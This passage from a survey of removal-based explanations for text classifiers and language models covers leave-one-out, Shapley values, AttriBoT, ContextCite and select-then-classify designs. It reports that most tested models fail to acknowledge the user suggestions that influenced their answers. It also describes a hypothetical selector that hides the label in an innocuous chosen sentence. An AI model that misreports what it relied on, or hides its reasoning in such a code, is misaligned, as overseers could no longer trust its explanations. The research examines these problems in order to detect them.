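Leave-one-out was perfect when the model needed both words and much worse when either was enough, as the invented cases predict. It still found 71% of the redundant words, although their scores should be zero in theory. Removing one of them changed the probability slightly, and even a tiny change can rank a word above one with no effect. A ranking may therefore identify redundant evidence that a fixed threshold would exclude.

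### Removing more than one sentence

One remedy is to remove sentences in pairs as well, but this takes many more runs of the classifier. A document with 30 sentences has 435 pairs, so scoring the single sentences and the pairs takes 466 runs instead of 31. A judgment with 200 sentences has 19,900 pairs. Removing pairs also can't reveal that three sentences make the same point, because removing any two leaves the third.

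Delaunay's planted rules show how much this matters. The audit used interaction scores to test whether the code words were redundant or joint. One version compared only the effects of removing single words and pairs of words from the full text. Another, the Shapley interaction index, averaged the interaction over texts with different combinations of other words missing. The table gives the percentage of tests in which each version found the right pairs and the right type of rule.

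| Rule | Pairs removed from full text, probability | Averaged over subsets, probability | Averaged over subsets, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 79% | 82% | 100% |
| Any of three | 4% | 57% | 89% |
| Both of two | 96% | 100% | 92% |

Removing pairs of words almost always failed when any one of three words was enough. Averaging in log-odds worked much better on redundant words but slightly worse on joint ones, because log-odds magnify small changes in probabilities near zero. To limit computation, pairs were drawn from only the highest-scoring words in each text (at most six), so no pair could include a code word that the initial ranking missed.

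Removing whole paragraphs takes fewer runs and catches repetition within a paragraph, but not between paragraphs. One can also remove the lowest-scoring sentence, rescore the rest and repeat, as input reduction does with words. For 30 sentences, this takes at most 435 more runs after the first round of scoring. In the triage note, A might be removed first because its score is 0, and B's score would then rise to 0.85. The procedure would find B but would not show that A could have taken its place.

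One could also search for the smallest set of sentences that preserves the prediction. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) point out in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* that an exact search is generally impractical. They ran one only on film review sentences of up to 25 words, about half of their data.

De Cao and colleagues also argue that searching for the smallest part of the input that preserves the answer can mislead even when the search succeeds. They trained a small network to decide whether a series of digits had more 8s than 1s. For the series 8, 8, 3, 1, 3, 9, the smallest set that preserves the answer is a single 8. But the network was more than 99% accurate, so it must have been counting both 8s and 1s. They call this problem hindsight bias, because the network may have used a digit that turns out to be dispensable.

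Leave-one-out would do better than the search on this series, though not perfectly. Deleting either 8 leaves one of each digit and changes the answer, so both 8s count as important. Deleting the 1 doesn't change the answer. If the series had a third 8, no single deletion would change the answer, so leave-one-out would count none of the digits as important.

De Cao and colleagues' own method trains small networks to predict which parts of the input the original network doesn't need, based on that network's internal states. After the first layer, this method gave equal credit to all the 8s and 1s. It avoids a new search for every input, but it requires the model's internal states, which users of commercial classifiers often can't access.

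Coalition methods, such as ContextCite, designed for text written by language models, need only the model's outputs, but they have to sample a fairly large number of subsets. On three-way questions in Delaunay's audit, KernelSHAP's ranking had a correlation of 0.67 with a ranking based on 1,024 subsets when it used 128 subsets, and 0.84 when it used 512. The 512-subset and 1,024-subset rankings still differed somewhat in their top fifth of words. These figures come from only ten inputs, and the number of subsets a document needs will depend on its length and on how its sentences interact.

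### Objections to Shapley values

Shapley values depend on how we divide up the text. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of one feature can change the values of all the features, even if the model's predictions stay the same. Their proof concerns methods that estimate the missing features from the remaining ones, but the arithmetic also applies to deletion. Suppose we add C, an exact copy of the seizure sentence B, to the triage note, and the probability stays at 0.95 as long as any of the three sentences is present. Each sentence now gets a third of 0.85, or 0.283. The seizure's total share rises from 0.425 to 0.567 and the blood pressure's falls to 0.283, only because the note mentions the seizure twice.

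The sentence splitter can have a similar effect. If it split sentence B of the fact check into two halves, both necessary, A's value would also fall from 0.425 to 0.283, but A's removal score would stay at 0.85. Copying can still change removal scores. If B were the only decisive sentence in a note, adding a copy of it would reduce its removal score from 0.85 to 0.

Kumar and colleagues also object to how missing features are filled in. Filling them in realistically requires an extra model of how the features are related, which may capture relationships that the classifier never learned, while ignoring the other features produces out-of-distribution inputs. For text, coalition methods usually delete or mask the missing sentences. They therefore rely on the classifier's response to documents with many sentences missing, and KernelSHAP also uses the empty document, whereas leave-one-out removes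 only one sentence at a time.

Averaging can also hide an effect. Suppose a model's output is 0.5 for an empty document, 0.7 with only sentence A, 0.9 with only sentence B and 0.7 with both. A raises the output by 0.2 on its own and lowers it by 0.2 when added to B, so its Shapley value, the average of the two changes, is 0. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can be zero for features that matter to a prediction and non-zero for features that don't. Here a feature matters if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction.

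*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the argument to yes/no functions with any number of variables and shows that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones. Both papers prove that such functions exist, but they do not establish how often trained text classifiers behave like them. In Delaunay's tests, KernelSHAP ranked the code words highest every time.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a broader result about methods, such as SHAP, that are both complete (the scores add up to the total effect) and linear (the scores for a sum of models are the sums of their scores). For reasonably flexible models, such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model will behave. The two invented cases show how this can happen, since A has a value of 0.425 in both,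 but deleting it has no effect in one and lowers the probability by 0.85 in the other.

Removal scores are linear but not complete, so this theorem doesn't apply to them. That doesn't make them a better general measure of importance. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what we want to know and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer that question. We can delete the blood pressure reading and run the model once to find out whether the triage decision depends on it, but we have to delete both the reading and the report of a seizure to find out whether the decision would stay the same if both were wrong.

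## Do the scores work for large language models that answer from long texts?

A language model that answers a question about a contract returns text instead of a class, so researchers track the probability of its answer. They keep the answer the model gave after reading the full contract, remove one sentence from the contract, and compute how likely the model is to write the same answer now.

### Rescoring an answer or generating a new one

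Let A be the answer, Q the question and C the supplied text, or context. The removal score of sentence i is

s_i = log p(A | Q, C) − log p(A | Q, C without sentence i)

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and p(A | Q, C) is the product of these probabilities over the tokens in the answer. Suppose a model answers "The warranty lasts two years" with a probability of 0.40, and removing clause 14 lowers the probability to 0.02. The score of clause 14 is ln(0.40/0.02), or about 3.0, which means the answer is twenty times less likely without the clause.

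A score for a whole answer can mix several effects. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model reads twelve short news items and has to say what colour a new coating turns when heated. It answers that the coating turns blue above 400 degrees. Removing the item about the coating should make both "blue" and "400" less likely, although the question was only about the colour.

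*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) lets the user select one statement in the answer and scores only the tokens of that statement, given the part of the answer that comes before it. If the answer mentions twice that the coating turns blue, the news item may therefore get a low score for the second mention, because the model can copy "blue" from its own earlier sentence.

Instead of rescoring the original answer, one can have the model write a new answer from the shortened text. The two methods can disagree. If the removed sentence contained the word "lasts", the model might now write "The warranty period is two years". The probability of the original wording could then fall from 0.40 to 0.10, a removal score of 1.4, although the new answer means the same thing. New answers also hide smaller effects, because the model will usually still write its original answer if the probability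 falls from 0.90 to 0.60. Someone has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, and a single new answer is weak evidence when the model samples its words at random.

Rescoring requires log-probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) leaves the Claude and GPT-5 families out of its comparison for this reason. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only text. It trains one network to tell a model's real prompt-response pairs from mismatched ones, then uses that network to train a second one that picks the prompt sentences behind a chosen output sentence. Once trained, the second network needs no further calls to the language model. But it learns which sentences tend to go together,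 and Rezaee and colleagues describe the result as observational rather than causal.

### Making the scores affordable

Scoring each sentence requires running the model again on the rest of the text, so doubling the number of sentences roughly quadruples the computation. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several shortcuts to make the scoring practical for models with around 70 billion parameters.

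AttriBoT's simplest speedup is to reuse earlier computation. Large language models process text from left to right, and what they compute for a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Removing sentence 40 therefore leaves everything computed for the first 39 sentences unchanged. AttriBoT stores these intermediate results, called keys and values, and recomputes only what follows the removed sentence. This saves about half of the computation and changes the scores only by rounding errors.

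Another shortcut, used in AttriBoT, is to remove whole paragraphs one at a time, join the few with the highest scores into a shorter text, and score only the sentences in that text. For a text of ten paragraphs with five sentences each, scoring every sentence directly requires the model to read the equivalent of 2,450 sentences after the first full run. Searching by paragraph and keeping two paragraphs reduces this to 550.

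AttriBoT can also compute the scores with a smaller model from the same family. It measures how removing each sentence changes the probability that the small model assigns to the large model's answer. As a compromise, the small model can score every sentence, and the large model can then rescore only the highest-scoring ones.

| Shortcut | Approximate speed-up | Accuracy (Llama models, questions from HotpotQA) |
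|---|---|---|
| Storing keys and values | 2 in theory, 1.6 in practice | Same scores, apart from rounding |
| Paragraphs first | Number of sentences per paragraph, for long texts | Correlation of 0.97 between a paragraph's score and the sum of its sentences' scores |
| Smaller model | Ratio of the model sizes | Correlation with the 70B model's scores of 0.94 for an 8B model and 0.88 for a 1B model |
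| Smaller model chooses, large model rescores | Ratio of the model sizes, for long texts | The 8B model's top ten include 85% of the sentences with outlying scores |

Combinations of these shortcuts were more than 300 times as fast as the exact calculation. At that speed, scoring the context takes about a thirtieth of the time the model needs to write the answer. The combinations lose some accuracy. In the last row, the small model leaves out 15% of the important sentences, so the large model never rescores them.

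ContextCite removes many sentences at once. It samples random subsets of the context, so that on average half of the sentences are missing, and records the log-odds of the original answer for each subset. It then fits a linear model:

log-odds of A ≈ b + w_1·v_1 + … + w_n·v_n

Here v_i is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weight w_i is the sentence's score. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, the context has 98 sentences and the method uses 32 random subsets. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, so ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. This works if an answer depends on only a few sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this was usually the case for both news summaries and answers to questions. They counted a sentence as relevant if removing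 it changed the answer's probability by a factor of at least two.

ContextCite's weights match removal scores measured in log-odds only if each sentence's effect doesn't depend on which other sentences are present. Otherwise, a weight reflects a sentence's average effect in texts with about half of the sentences missing, whereas the removal score reflects its effect in the full text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no method can beat exact leave-one-out scores on a test that removes only the top sentence (the reason is given in the section on deletion tests).

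That makes a result in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* surprising. With Llama 3 8B on questions about Wikipedia articles, removing ContextCite's top choice lowered the log-probability by 64, while removing AttriBoT's lowered it by only 39. With Qwen3 8B, the drops were 62 for ContextCite and 100 for AttriBoT. If AttriBoT's scores had been exact, its drop with Llama could not have been the smaller one. Either its shortcuts missed the most influential sentence in many of the texts, or the two methods did not score the same answers and text units.

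### An approximation with a guarantee

Neither AttriBoT nor ContextCite guarantees how far its scores are from the exact ones. Liaw and colleagues offer such a guarantee. They replace the choice between keeping and removing part i of the text with a dial w_i, which runs from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed). Let φ(w) be the log-probability of the answer at the settings w. With e_i standing for the setting that removes only part i, a Taylor expansion around the full text gives

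φ(e_i) = φ(0) + slope_i + curvature_i + higher-order terms

One backward pass through the network, the same calculation used in training, gives the slopes for all the parts at once. The curvature is harder to compute because it comes from a table T with an entry for every pair of parts. The algorithm needs only the diagonal entries T_ii, which it estimates without computing the table. In a simplified version, we give each part i a random sign g_i of +1 or −1 and measure how the slopes change in the direction g. For part i, this gives the sum of T_ij·g_j over all j. Multiplying by g_i leaves T_ii plus terms with random signs, which cancel out when we average over many directions. Each random measurement is called a sketch. Liaw and colleagues use complex random numbers, so the same method also works for higher-order terms. They also identify the parts whose estimates are likely to be least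 accurate and remove those directly.

The number of runs needed for an error proportional to ε grows as √log(1/ε)/ε and doesn't depend on the length of the text. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can reduce this number by more than a constant factor. For ε = 0.01, the expression is about 215, before multiplying by a constant. The method would therefore save runs on texts with thousands of parts, but each run takes more computation than an ordinary one because it computes several orders of derivatives.

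The guarantee holds with 99% probability and only if the model is "stable", which roughly means that the higher-order terms shrink quickly, at a rate that doesn't depend on the length of the text. Liaw and colleagues checked this on the twelve news items with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The terms shrank over the four orders measured, but the researchers kept the item about the coating in place throughout and scored it exactly, so the check didn't cover the one item that mattered. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept. The algorithm reduces the model's attention to a passage instead of deleting the words, so it approximates a masking score, and it needs access to the model's internals.

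Even a perfect approximation would have the same faults as the exact scores. Liu and colleagues call their method faithful to the large model when it reproduces that model's leave-one-out scores, whether or not those scores show what the model relied on. Suppose paragraphs 2 and 9 of a contract both state the warranty period. The exact scores of both statements are close to zero, and an algorithm with a small guaranteed error will also give them scores close to zero. AttriBoT's paragraph search might discard paragraph 9 and keep paragraph 2, whose sentence would then get a high score in the shortened text. Liu and colleagues' measure would count this as an error, but the user would at least see where the answer came from.

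### When the model already knows the answer

The second copy of a fact can also be in the model's weights, as with the Pink Floyd claim in the previous section. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* gives the example of a manual page that correctly describes a function in an old version of a programming library. The page supports the model's answer but gets a low score, as an irrelevant page would, because the model can give the same answer without it.

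To study this, the researchers fine-tuned three models on a collection of cybersecurity texts, so they knew what the models had been taught. For each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, they assembled six relevant passages, three from that collection and three from texts they had held back. They tested AttriBoT, ContextCite and two other attribution methods.

They first compared each method's ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning, using a measure of overlap that gives most weight to the top of the list. Identical rankings score 1, and two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.32 on average. The four methods scored between 0.34 and 0.56, and AttriBoT scored 0.36, 0.34 and 0.47 on the three models. On the two smaller models, its rankings before and after fine-tuning overlapped barely more than random orderings would.

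The researchers argue that a faithful method should give a passage the same score whether or not the model has already learned its content. That is debatable if faithfulness means reporting what the model relied on. A model that has learned the answer may depend less on the passage, and the passage's score should then fall. The near-random agreement may also arise because tiny differences determine the order of the passages once none of them has much effect.

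The researchers also used the scores to predict which passages came from the fine-tuning texts. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They kept only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without any passages. Since the model needed none of the six passages, including the three it never saw in fine-tuning, it is not surprising that removing them did not distinguish the two groups.

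Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, get their labels by changing a fact instead of removing it. They ask the model a question, find a value, such as a year, that occurs in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replace it in the passages with a false one, and ask again. They conclude that the model used the passages if it reports the false value, or its memory if it repeats the original. They discard cases in which the model reports both values or neither.

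In the smallest of six models, 1.2% of the claims came from memory, compared with 13.3% in the largest, Qwen2.5 14B, and 15.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still cited a passage.

Abbas and colleagues then tested whether leave-one-out scores could separate the two kinds of claim. They used AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so 0.5 is chance. Leave-one-out scores reached 0.54 to 0.67, depending on the model. Another method did better, averaging 0.79. It compares the model's predictions at the exact token in dispute when the model is given all the passages and when it is given none. But Abbas and colleagues conclude that even this comparison measures what information was stored in the model, not what information the model used.

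Their labels have a similar limit. On Qwen2.5 7B, 4.6% of the claims counted as coming from memory when the false date was two to five years off, and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. So the model sometimes follows a passage with a small error and rejects one with a large error. In the original text, the passage and the model's memory agree, so we can't tell from the experiment which one produced the answer.

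### Finding unsupported sentences in an answer

A model may have made up a sentence in its answer if removing the context, or any part of it, barely changes the sentence's probability. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) tests this as a warning signal. A scoring model computes the average log-probability per token of each sentence in a finished answer, first with the full context, then with no context, and then with each of five chunks removed, one at a time.

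The table gives the AUC for ranking unsupported sentences above supported ones. RAGTruth mixes summaries, descriptions of data and answers to questions. TofuEval has meeting summaries, and RAGBench has short answers to questions.

| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context against no context | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| All removal measures, plus fluency and length | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
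| ContextCite | 0.736 | 0.699 | 0.668 |
| MiniCheck, a trained fact-checker | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Language model as judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

Removing the whole context worked better than removing one chunk at a time, which reached only about 0.71 on RAGTruth. Redundant evidence may explain part of the difference. Bouke attributes the weak results on RAGBench partly to memory, because a model can often answer a short factual question without the source.

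The judge was more accurate on all three datasets, but the removal method can use much less computation. With a scoring model of 1.5 billion parameters, the comparison with no context reached 0.717 on RAGTruth with about a forty-seventh of the judge's computation. Single removals also identify a chunk to show a reviewer, the one whose removal lowered the sentence's probability most. Three annotators looked at 120 supported sentences and found that this chunk fully or partly supported the sentence in 82.5% of cases.

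A chunk can support an answer even if the answer didn't come from it. None of the scoring models had written the answers, so the scores measure how one model responds to another model's sentences. A reviewer can use the scores to find suspicious sentences, but we could use them to explain why the original model wrote a sentence only if we knew that the two models respond to the context in similar ways.

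### Whether one model's scores predict another's

Chlenski and colleagues gave eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families 3,270 yes/no questions, each with a Wikipedia passage, and removed one sentence of the prompt at a time. For every pair of models, they calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's scores that a straight-line fit to the other model's scores can explain.

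| What they compared | Median r² over all pairs |
|---|---|
| Answers (log-odds of yes against no) | 0.72 |
| Removal scores for sentences | 0.45 |
| Removal scores for words | 0.17 |

For sentences, shuffled scores gave an r² of 0.175, and repeated measurements suggested that at least 0.913 was attainable despite measurement noise. The median is therefore well above chance but far below the attainable level. Pairs ranged from 0.03, for one that included a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, to 0.83, for two versions of Llama 70B.

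Part of the gap between the first two rows exists because models that agree on yes or no automatically have similar log-odds. When the comparison was limited to questions that both models got right and that shared the same correct answer, agreement on log-odds fell to about 0.2, while agreement on the removal scores rose to 0.51 for one answer and 0.56 for the other. So two models that both answer a question correctly agree more on the evidence than the overall figure suggests.

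These results look worse than Liu and colleagues' correlations of 0.88 and 0.94 between small and large Llama models, which square to 0.77 and 0.88, still much higher than 0.45. But Liu and colleagues compared models within one family, and all of them scored the same answer, written by the largest model. Their texts also contain many irrelevant paragraphs, and a few sentences with very high scores can produce a strong correlation even if the models disagree about the rest. In Chlenski and colleagues' study, the two Qwen models that agreed best, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, reached an r² of only 0.56. Developers should therefore test a small model on their own task before using it in place of a larger one.

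Chlenski and colleagues show when one model is likely to work as a stand-in for another. They used Qwen2.5 14B to predict which sentence of the passage had the highest removal score for GPT-4o. In the third of prompts where a single sentence supported Qwen's answer most strongly, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing by word overlap and 29% for guessing at random. In the other two thirds, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help predict which group a prompt fell into.

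Two models can reach the same answer from different sentences, so a low r² between their scores doesn't mean either model's scores are wrong. Attention weights, by contrast, were very similar across the open models (median r² of 0.90), but they explained almost none of the variation in removal scores (r² of 0.002).

### Checking a model's own account of its answer

We can also ask a model what its answer relied on, instead of probing it from outside. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) uses removal to check whether the model's reply is true. In the main test, a user asks a question and suggests an answer, and the model has to end its reply by naming the information it relied on, or "none". The researchers then ask the question four more times without the suggestion. If the model gave the suggested answer at first and at most one of the four new answers matches it,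 the suggestion counts as influential. If the model first gave a different answer, or if at least three new answers match the suggestion, it doesn't count. The researchers leave out cases with exactly two matches.

The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on influential and on non-influential suggestions, so a model that always replies "none" scores 0.50. Eleven leading commercial and open models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them acknowledged only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also wrongly reported 65% of the non-influential suggestions as influential.

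Zhou and colleagues then trained smaller models to do better. Their method, CREDIT, corrects only the closing statement in a model's own replies to match the removal test, then fine-tunes the model on the corrected replies. The last two columns cover only answers that agreed with the suggestion. They are the harder test, because a model can do well overall by crediting the user whenever its answer matches the suggestion.

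| Model | All answers, before | All answers, after | Agreeing answers, before | Agreeing answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

Training the models to acknowledge the suggestion in their reasoning did not have this effect. After this training, Qwen3 8B reached 0.74 in its reasoning, but its closing statement stayed at 0.50. The skill also transferred poorly between kinds of source. Training on user suggestions alone lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy on software tool output from 0.72 to 0.53, but training on four kinds of source raised it to 0.84.

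Both the training labels and the correct test answers come from removal, so the high scores show that a model can learn to predict how it would have answered without the suggestion. They don't show that it can observe its own reasoning, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim that it can. When CREDIT names a source, the full statement includes the claim that the model would not have given this answer without that source. Removal is the right reference for that claim because it tests whether the answer changes when the source is gone.

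"None" is harder to justify, because under the removal test it means only that the answer would probably have been the same without the source. Zhou and colleagues point out that the source may still have reinforced an answer the model would have given anyway. A wrong suggestion that prompts the model to correct itself also counts as non-influential, because the final answer doesn't match it.

The rule would also fail on redundant evidence. If a user's suggestion and a retrieved passage both name the right year, and the model wouldn't have known it otherwise, the test would label both non-influential and train the model to reply "none". Zhou and colleagues' prompts had either one source or sources that contradicted each other, so this case did not come up. Redundant evidence would be common in ordinary use, because a search often returns several pages with the same fact.

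## Can a model be built so that the selected sentences are the ones it used?

A developer who hasn't yet chosen a classifier can build one whose prediction depends on only a few sentences and show those sentences to the user, instead of explaining a classifier from the outside.

### Classifying from one sentence at a time

Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, trained BERT to label a document from a single sentence, without marking which sentence held the evidence. In one of their examples, from the fact-checking dataset FEVER, the claim is "Joan Crawford has had four marriages", and two sentences in the accompanying article each support it. One reads "Crawford married four times." The other says that her first three marriages ended in divorce and the last with her husband's death.

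The model pairs the claim with each sentence separately. It also considers the claim alone, because some claims can be judged without any context. The same network gives each of these candidates a raw score for every label, and the highest score is the candidate's confidence, c_i. In training, each candidate also has a loss, l_i, which is large if the candidate gives the correct label a low probability. Confident candidates count more towards the total:

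w_i = exp(c_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(c_j/τ)

total loss = Σ_i w_i · l_i

The setting τ controls how strongly the weights favour confident candidates. With invented scores and τ = 1, the calculation for the Crawford claim might look like this:

| Claim paired with | Score for "supports" | Score for "refutes" | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Crawford married four times." | 5 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| The sentence about divorces and a death | 4 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
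| A sentence about her withdrawal from public life | 0.5 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| No sentence | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.69 |

The total loss is 0.03, compared with 0.42 if all four candidates counted equally. The model can reduce this loss by labelling informative sentences correctly and by becoming less confident about the rest. It can't ignore every sentence, because the weights must add up to 1. It predicts the label of the most confident candidate and presents that candidate's sentence as the evidence.

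Deleting any sentence other than the selected one leaves the prediction unchanged, because the network scores each sentence without seeing the others. But the selected sentence can still get a misleadingly low removal score. If we delete "Crawford married four times", the model switches to the sentence about the divorces, and the probability of "supports" falls only from 0.993 to 0.982. The removal score is about 0.01, even though the deleted sentence was the only one from the article that the model used for its original prediction.

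Glockner and colleagues compared this model with ordinary BERT and with a version that also learned from human-annotated evidence. The table gives percentages averaged over three training runs. If a document had several alternative pieces of evidence, they scored the model's selection against the closest one, so either Crawford sentence would count as correct.

| Dataset | Ordinary BERT: accuracy | One sentence: accuracy | One sentence: evidence F1 | With annotated evidence: accuracy | With annotated evidence: evidence F1 |
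|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.2 | 90.1 | 79.7 | 90.7 | 91.9 |
| MultiRC | 67.7 | 66.8 | 21.4 | 69.1 | 46.1 |
| Film reviews | 90.1 | 60.6 | 40.4 | 85.8 | 72.6 |

On FEVER, using a single sentence barely reduced accuracy. But every candidate also includes the claim, and the claim's wording can reveal the label. On a test set designed to make such clues useless, the single-sentence model had a macro F1 of 65.1%, and ordinary BERT had 64.5%. Both models therefore seem to have relied heavily on the claims, and the selected sentence doesn't show this. We could check by comparing the model's output for the claim and sentence together with its output for the claim alone. This would be a removal score that doesn't require an unfamiliar input, since the model saw claims on their own in training.

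MultiRC questions are supposed to require several sentences. A model that always found one of two necessary sentences would have an evidence F1 of only 67%. This model scored 21.4%, with a standard deviation of 15 points between runs, yet it answered almost as accurately as ordinary BERT. The best version's chosen sentence was annotated evidence 79% of the time when it correctly accepted an answer and 36% of the time when it correctly rejected one. It may have rejected answers because it found no support for them.

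Ordinary BERT seems to use similar shortcuts. Its macro F1 was 93% on the 2,314 test questions that three single-sentence models all answered correctly, but 12% on the 641 that none of them did. Glockner and colleagues conclude that a high score on MultiRC does not show that a model can combine sentences. They also let the model select two sentences, but without annotated evidence it selected two in no more than 1.3% of cases, so the design is little help when the evidence depends on several sentences together.

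### Reviews that contain both praise and complaints

This design does not work well for film reviews because they often contain evidence for both labels. In one negative review, four sentences in a row praise the actors, their scenes together and a subplot, and the next contains the criticism that the film "ultimately fails". The model is trained to predict "negative" from each of these sentences, so it must either learn to treat praise as negative or become less confident about praise. Both make positive reviews harder to recognise. The models correctly labelled 93% of negative reviews but only 32% of positive ones.

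This conflict doesn't arise in FEVER, where a document contains evidence for a claim or against it, but not both, so the model only has to be unsure about irrelevant sentences. Glockner and colleagues also blame the length of the reviews and the small training set of 1,600. But even a well-trained model of this kind couldn't weigh praise against complaints. In the four-sentence review from the first section, it would predict "negative" if it was more confident about "The last half hour drags" than about any other sentence.

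### Selecting first and classifying second

A model that selects several passages before classifying them can weigh them against each other. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) presents FRESH, a method that selects text before classifying it. FRESH trains one model on complete texts and uses its attention weights or gradients to score the words. It keeps the highest-scoring words, or the continuous passage with the highest total score, and discards the rest. It then trains a new classifier that receives only the kept text as input. The table compares macro F1 on complete texts with the best result from four ways of selecting words.

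| Dataset | Share of text kept | Complete text | Best selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST) | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| News articles | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference (abstracts) | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 |

Jain and colleagues describe these results as nearly as good as those for complete texts. This is true of film reviews and MultiRC, but not of SST, where sentences average 17 words and the classifier receives only about three. Most parts of a film review give some indication of the verdict, so the result on film reviews is weaker evidence of good selection than it seems. People who read only a random continuous 30% of a review labelled it correctly 84% of the time, compared with 92% for the passages FRESH selected.

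The word scores don't have to explain the first model faithfully, because the guarantee applies only to the final classifier. Leave-one-sentence-out scores could therefore be used to select the sentences. If they missed redundant evidence, the final classifier might be less accurate, but the selected sentences would still be its entire input. The choice of scoring method affects accuracy. In a later test on Yelp reviews, *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) reports an F1 of 97.1 for FRESH with DeepLift scores, slightly above the 96.9 for complete texts.

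Leonhardt, Rudra and Anand (2021), in *Extractive Explanations for Interpretable Text Ranking*, rank documents by relevance to a search query. A selector scores each sentence in a document, and BERT ranks the document from the 20 highest-scoring sentences. They train the two models together. Choosing some sentences and discarding the rest would normally block the training signal from reaching the selector, so they use a smooth approximation of that choice during training.

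On one collection of web documents, their simpler selector scored 0.597 on a measure of ranking quality for which 1 is perfect. BERT scored 0.581 when given the start of each document and 0.492 when given 20 random sentences. On two other collections, the selector did slightly worse than BERT given the start. In more than 90% of cases on the first collection, some of the selected text came after the point where ordinary BERT's input is cut off. The two systems performed about equally well on partly different text, probably because the documents are repetitive. The selections explain the new system's rankings, but they don't show which text ordinary BERT used.

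Leonhardt and colleagues also tested whether the selections would expose a shortcut. They added the sentence "THIS IS A BUG" to every relevant document in the training and test data, and the ranking model learned to rely on it. The selector almost always gave this sentence the highest score, so anyone who read the selections would have noticed the problem.

### What the selection leaves unexplained

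A user can see which sentences reached the final model but not why the selector chose them. In another of Leonhardt and colleagues' examples, the claim is that a commodore ranks above a rear admiral. The selector chose five sentences from an article on rear admirals but missed the one that settles the question, so this relevant article was ranked only 23rd. The selection shows that the ranking model never received that sentence, but not why the selector left it out. Jain and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in FRESH.

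The choice of sentence can also encode the label. Suppose a selector reads a whole film review and passes the final classifier "Great cast." if it classifies the review as positive, and "We saw it on a Tuesday." if negative. The final classifier can learn this code and predict accurately. It uses only the selected sentence, but the selector has already determined the label from text the user doesn't see. Such a highlight is faithful but socially misaligned, in the sense of *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*.

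Joint training could encourage such a code, because the selector learns whatever helps the final model. FRESH trains its parts separately, so its first model is not rewarded for producing a code. However, the first model still reads the whole text, and the final classifier can exploit any pattern in what the first model selects. Glockner and colleagues' model avoids this particular problem because it scores each sentence independently of the others.

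A selected sentence may also contain words that made no difference to the prediction. Glockner and colleagues claim faithfulness only for whole sentences, and Leonhardt and colleagues accept that their ranking model may use only part of its 20 sentences. When a model reads each sentence separately, it also can't use the surrounding text to identify who "her" refers to in a sentence about "her first three marriages". Glockner and colleagues therefore recommend showing users the evidence in its original context.

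### Training a model on missing text

Another approach keeps the full document but trains the model on texts with gaps, as Hase and colleagues did, so that a removal score no longer depends on an unfamiliar kind of input. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) includes a simple check of whether this works. If every word is masked, a classifier can do no better than always predict the most common class. After ordinary fine-tuning, models did worse than this, so the masks were distorting their predictions. Including masked texts in fine-tuning largely solved the problem without reducing performance on complete texts, but it took up to about twice as many passes through the data and was unstable on two artificial tasks.

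Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, extend this idea to a language model's initial training. They call an explanation faithful if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict, within a chosen tolerance, how the output changes when someone alters the input.
- **Validity:** the model's training covered inputs altered in this way.

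They define a word's importance as the change in the output's raw score when a mask replaces the word. This is a removal score for a single word, so it agrees with that one removal by definition, but training has to ensure validity.

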